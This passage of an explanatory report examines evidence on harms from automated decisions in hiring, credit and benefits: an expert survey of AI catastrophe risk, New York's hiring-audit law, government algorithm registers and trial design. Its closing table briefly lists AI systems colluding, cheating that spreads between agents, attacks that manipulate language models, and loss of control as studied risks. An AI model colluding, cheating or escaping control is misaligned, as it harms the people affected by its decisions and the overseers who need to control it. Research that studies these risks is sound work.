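
The study's definition of catastrophe includes a financial loss of $100 billion, so a 10% chance of catastrophe is not necessarily a 10% chance of mass death. If losses add up over the five years, $20 billion a year is enough. Wrongful refusals of jobs, loans or insurance would reach that total if 5 million people each lost $4,000 a year. One participant used a similar threshold, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to keep the effects of biased models below $20 billion a year.

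The scale is also inconsistent between kinds of harm. It classes "clear to systemic discrimination" as minor, the same level as a loss of as little as $10,000. On the unequal-treatment measure alone, discrimination would have to amount to worldwide oppression to count as catastrophic. An expert who thought about money could therefore rate biased hiring as much more severe than one who thought about unequal treatment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across areas, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify.

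Average severity can be high even when an expert gives catastrophe no chance. For discrimination under business as usual, another expert put 70% on substantial harm, 30% on severe harm and 0% on catastrophe. The average severity is still 3.3 (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 4), not far below the panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities.

One participant raised a more basic question, whether the experts should rate all the harm a system does or only the harm it adds compared with the alternative. The example was a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then receive fewer transplants. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. Depending on the comparison, the formula could account for dozens or hundreds of deaths a year, or far fewer. The same question applies to a hiring model that replaces biased recruiters.

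Readers also cannot add up the percentages for different risks, because the risks may overlap. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described aspects of the same event. For example, a cyberattack by a dangerous model that was released too early because of competition and weak regulation could fit four of the categories. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

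### Who the experts were

The researchers invited people from their database of authors, conference participants and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, advertised through professional networks and let people nominate themselves. Of the 826 people invited from the database or after a colleague nominated them, 163 completed the survey. This implies that about 40% of the panel came through advertising or self-nomination.

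To qualify, participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These requirements are sensible for a survey with 24 technical categories, but people who choose to work on AI risk and then volunteer for a survey about it are probably more worried than other AI specialists. Only nine participants worked for leading AI companies, and 79% of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America.

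The panel also has ties to the literature it might seem to confirm. Many of the paper's co-authors were participants. The co-authors include Scott McLean, who led the review of artificial general intelligence, and Delaram Golpayegani, who worked on the AIAAIC harm classification. Peter Slattery, who led the MIT risk collection, helped design the study. The anonymous format reduces the influence of well-known participants on the rest, but the panel is still not independent of the field its members come from.

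The averages can also hide strong disagreement. If 85 experts give a risk a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and 15 give it 60%, the average is 10.7%, even though most of the panel thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of extreme outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record.

### Why forecasting tournaments gave lower figures

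Participants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of precisely defined events, and some have a record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues report tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. The Delphi panel's highest figure, 21.5%, is more than 60 times the top of that range.

Much of the difference may come from how catastrophe was defined. One of the main tournaments, described in a 2023 report by Karger and colleagues, required 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required 1 million deaths or one of several alternatives. If each tenfold increase in deaths made an event one-third as likely, raising the threshold from 1 million to 800 million would turn a 10% chance into about 0.4%, close to the tournaments' upper figure. Nobody knows whether AI catastrophes would follow this pattern, but the example shows that two groups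 could give very different numbers without disagreeing about the danger.

The participants also differed. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. That record is a good reason to take superforecasters seriously, but they earned it mostly on questions that resolved within a few years and had comparable past cases. Specialists may know more about how an AI system could fail, but few have had their probability estimates scored. The tournament forecasts are also older, and neither group had seen the AI systems of late 2026.

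Saeri and colleagues consider their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", citing a Metaculus question about 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This standard is loose, since estimates of 2% and 20% would meet it. The question also sets a much lower threshold for deaths than the Delphi study and a higher one for financial losses, so it offers only a rough check.

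The tournament figures are of little use for judging the risks of automated decisions. Biased or carelessly designed systems could wrongly refuse work, credit or benefits to tens of millions of people without causing anything like 800 million deaths, so a forecaster could expect that harm and still put the chance of catastrophe close to zero.

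## Why is evidence from real use so scarce?

Organisations that automate decisions seldom publish how many they make, what happens to the people they refuse, or how their systems work, and some never record this information. Disclosure laws have helped less than their supporters hoped, mainly because the laws tend to let each organisation judge whether it has anything to disclose. Audits and experiments provide some of the missing evidence, but each method is suited to only some questions.

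### Nobody knows the total

Calculating a rate of harm requires the number of harmful decisions and the total number of decisions. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 200 people, the rate is 20% for 1,000 applicants but 0.01% for 2 million. The total is usually missing. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, a study of New York City's law on hiring algorithms, found no reliable source for the share of employers that use such tools. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, cite an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but that figure does not show how many let the software reject anyone.

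### People missing from the records

Organisations rarely learn what would have happened to the people they turned away. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and lends to 600 people, of whom 540 repay. Its records don't show how many of the other 400 would have repaid, so it may have wrongly refused none of them or, if they would have repaid at the same 90% rate, 360.

The bank could estimate how many of its 400 refusals were wrong by lending to a random 40 of those applicants. If 20 repaid, between a third and two-thirds of the refusals were probably wrong. Few banks would want to run this test, since the other 20 loans would fail.

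An employment service in Barcelona shows how much can go unrecorded. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and send employers a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency kept no record of the candidates whom a search left out, and did not systematically record what happened after it sent a shortlist. The audit could therefore compare how often different groups were shortlisted, but could not assess whether the right people were.

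The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed this, because a group with no records has no selection rate.

### Closed systems and old data

TalentClue's owner did not disclose how the platform matches and ranks candidates, or the results of any fairness tests, to the auditor or even to Barcelona Activa. The analysts did not record which keywords they searched for or why they dropped a candidate. When the auditor found a disparity, it was often impossible to tell whether the platform or an analyst had caused it. The funding also limited the audit to bias and fairness, so the auditor did not separately assess the system's reliability.

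The audit was published in August 2026, almost four years after its data ended. Over the five years it covered, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, so even an accurate study of 2017 would have been wrong about 2022. Language models change faster than that. Bengio and colleagues say this creates an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench a rule that does not work, but people may suffer harm while governments wait for conclusive data.

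### Missing comparisons and missing countries

Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias before testing a model, but few organisations do this. Wright and colleagues point out that no law requires employers to disclose bias among their human reviewers. An applicant who learns that a tool selects women at 85% of the rate it selects men cannot find out whether the employer's recruiters would treat her better.

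The research also covers a narrow range of places and decisions. Galdón-Clavell draws on earlier work on public employment and welfare systems in the Netherlands, Austria and Germany. Lower use may explain part of the shortage elsewhere, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, though even 5% of a country of 200 million would be 10 million users. A test on English CVs is poor evidence of how a model would rank CVs in Swahili or Tamil. Medicine accounts for 149 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed.

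### New York's experiment with compulsory disclosure

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The law doesn't set a minimum result that the tool must achieve in the audit. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using the same model can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

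Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for disclosures by 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider cannot tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Galdón-Clavell cites the result as 5% of "covered employers", but nobody knows how many of the 391 the law covered, and if it covered only the 18 with audit reports, compliance with the audit rule was 100%.

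Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. A published audit could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the maximum fine for a single continuing violation, $547,500 a year.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many revealed little about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer's audit may contain few or none of its own applicants. Some auditors used invented data, and one set of scores came from a random-number function. Employers often replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not tell whether a changed result reflected a new model or new applicants.

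In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.90 (45% ÷ 50%), and the employer does not know the sex of another 40 applicants. If all 40 were women whom the tool advanced, the ratio would be 1.21. If all 40 were women whom it rejected, the ratio would be 0.64. Under this second, extreme kind of assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below the 0.8 guideline. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share would have been 28%.

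Enforcement was weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor. The city department responsible for the law had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

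Some of these faults have simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, permanent copies of old audits and version numbers for tools. These steps would not end null compliance, but a law could do so by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool. Regulators can check a declaration more easily than they can interpret an employer's silence.

### Registers of government algorithms

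Public registers put disclosures in one place, but they still depend on agencies to report their own tools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, counted 125 records in the UK's register by April 2026. Reporting became mandatory in 2025 for central government departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies with some independence from ministers). Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the register's coverage when it calls the departments' records "a full picture" of central government services. The deadline at the end of 2025 applied only to tools that departments had identified by March of that year, and it did not cover arm's-length bodies.

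The Dutch Algorithm Register is much larger, with 1,424 entries in April 2026. In seven of the ten most recently updated entries, including one for a high-risk recruitment tool, the impact assessment field was blank. Ten entries are a small and unrepresentative sample, and a blank field does not prove that nobody carried out an assessment. But a jobseeker could not tell from the register whether anyone had assessed the recruitment tool.

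The number of Dutch entries rose from 675 to 1,000 in the first eight months of 2025, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament from the Dutch interior ministry. The responsible minister declined for now to make registration mandatory, and asked government auditors to test how complete and accurate the entries were. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, and it listed a record number in March 2026 (City & State, 2026). Neither increase shows whether agencies were using more algorithms or just reporting more of them.

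Agencies can also understate the risk of their own systems. Dutch government bodies classified 30 of their AI systems as high-risk, but the Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, warned that they had an incentive to avoid that label because it brings stricter rules. Private companies may be even harder to study. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, observes that the organisations most open about their algorithms are often public ones.

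### What each kind of study can establish

Even with full access, researchers would have to choose a method that fits their question.

| Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paired applications | Whether a name or other detail changes a decision | How real groups of applicants fare |
| Randomised access to AI advice | Whether advice changes decisions during the trial | Whether the effect lasts |
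| Staggered introduction | How the effect changes with experience | Effects beyond the trial period |
| Linked outcome records | Whether predictions came true | What would have happened to people whom nobody accepted |
| Incident reports | That a failure happened, and sometimes why | How often it happens |

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests language models for discrimination using paired applications, but it does not measure the impact ratio among an employer's real applicants. Suppose a tool favours applicants who have worked night shifts, and fewer women have. Swapping the names on applications would not change its decisions, but it could still select far fewer women. Whether that was fair would depend on whether the job involved night shifts.

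Researchers can use linked outcome records to track what happens to people after a decision. With employment records, for instance, they could check whether a rejected pharmacy technician later did the same job well elsewhere. This works only if another employer hires her, so the method is weakest for people whom every system rejects.

Incident reports depend on someone noticing a problem, which skews the databases towards visible harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Better monitoring within companies would solve only part of the problem. Sidhu and colleagues also note that AI, unlike established high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental-rights law, but mainly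 defines these as harm that has already happened. A bank that found and fixed a biased model before launch would probably have nothing to report, although other banks could learn from the mistake.

### Why a one-off experiment can mislead

People change how they use a tool as they get used to it. Suppose benefits officers decide 70% of claims correctly on their own. On their first day with an AI adviser, they weigh its advice carefully and get 80% right. Six months later, they accept whatever it recommends and get 66% right, while colleagues who never had the tool still get 70% right.

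Wang and Baiocchi separate the effects that a single result would mix together:

- Immediate effect: the change when someone first receives advice, here +10 points.
- Habituation effect: the further change from repeated use, here −14 points.
- Global effect: the sum of the two, which compares constant use with no use, here −4 points.

A tool that looks helpful in a one-day experiment may make decisions worse within six months. Such a short experiment can also underestimate a tool that confuses people at first but may help them once they have practised.

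Running the experiment for longer does not necessarily solve the problem. Many trials decide at random, case by case, whether to show the advice. If officers see it in half of their cases, they have only half the exposure they would have in normal use. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, and full exposure would eventually make officers 20 points more likely to follow it, whether or not a particular recommendation was right. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial would then underestimate the tool's benefit by 8 points:

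0.5 × 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.08.

The 0.5 is the missing exposure. The last term reflects that following the tool helps in 90% of cases and hurts in 10%. If officers instead learned to ignore a good tool, the trial would overestimate its benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi recommend staggered introduction, which measures these changes directly but needs many participants. In their simulations of automation bias, it had a lower overall error than case-by-case assignment only with more than about 175 decision-makers if past use had a strong influence, or more than about 3,700 if the influence was weak. If officers discuss the tool with one another, the agency may have to assign whole offices instead of individuals. The method also assumes that the tool stays the same throughout the trial, so it suits a fixed scoring model much better than a language model that the provider may replace halfway through.

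### How many applications a test needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether employers treat two groups of applicants differently. About 25% of applicants get a call back, and the researchers want to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, such as 26% against 24%. They use the usual 5% significance level, which limits the risk of finding a gap that does not exist, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. The number of applications they need from each group is

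n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 7,350.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The test needs about 14,700 applications in total, and four times as many to detect a 1-point gap.

Matched pairs can reduce this number by removing much of the variation unrelated to group membership. If employers gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs, about 1,200 pairs would be enough. Researchers can test a language model on thousands of pairs far more easily than they can send that many to real employers, which helps explain why laboratory evidence on hiring has grown so quickly.

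The calculation also explains why New York lets auditors pool data from several employers. An employer with 150 applicants from each group could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points or more, so an audit of its own data could easily miss a smaller one. Pooling makes the sample large enough but doesn't show how any one employer treats its applicants. Even large datasets can include too few people from small groups. Barcelona's records produced a sample of only 285 non-binary candidates, and Galdón-Clavell treats the result for them with caution.

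### The best evidence for each risk

In the table below, field evidence comes from real decisions or events, experimental evidence from controlled tests, and simulation evidence from invented markets or crises. "Argument" means that nobody has yet observed the harm itself. These labels describe how researchers have studied a risk, not how serious it is. Field evidence is sometimes weaker than a randomised experiment at establishing cause, because the experiment can rule out explanations that a before-and-after comparison cannot.

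| Risk | Best available kind of evidence | Systems studied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Field: outcome records and official inquiries | Fixed rules and trained predictors | Outcome records for language models |
| Unequal treatment | Field: outcome records; experiment: paired applications | Trained predictors; language models | Outcomes for people refused |
| Rejection by many organisations | Field: linked applications | Trained predictors | An independent measure of who was suitable |
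| Opacity | Field: court cases and audits | Credit scores and hiring platforms | Effect on people's ability to appeal |
| Loss of privacy | Experiment: tests of what models memorise | Language models | Frequency in real decisions |
| Manipulation by outsiders | Experiment: test attacks | Language models | Number of applicants who try |
| Over-reliance | Experiment: decisions with and without advice | Many kinds of decision support | Effects over months of use |
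| Loss of skill | Field: before-and-after comparison | A medical detection tool | A randomised control group |
| Unclear accountability | Field: individual cases | Several kinds | Any estimate of frequency |
| Collusion between systems | Simulation | Pricing programs and language models | Evidence from real markets |
| Cheating that spreads between agents | Experiment | AI agents | Tasks that involve decisions about people |
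| Escalation in military advice | Simulation | Language models | Evidence of how governments would use the advice |
| Loss of control | Argument, with related accidents and tests | AI agents | An agreed way to measure the risk |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Argument | AI across society | A way to measure influence |
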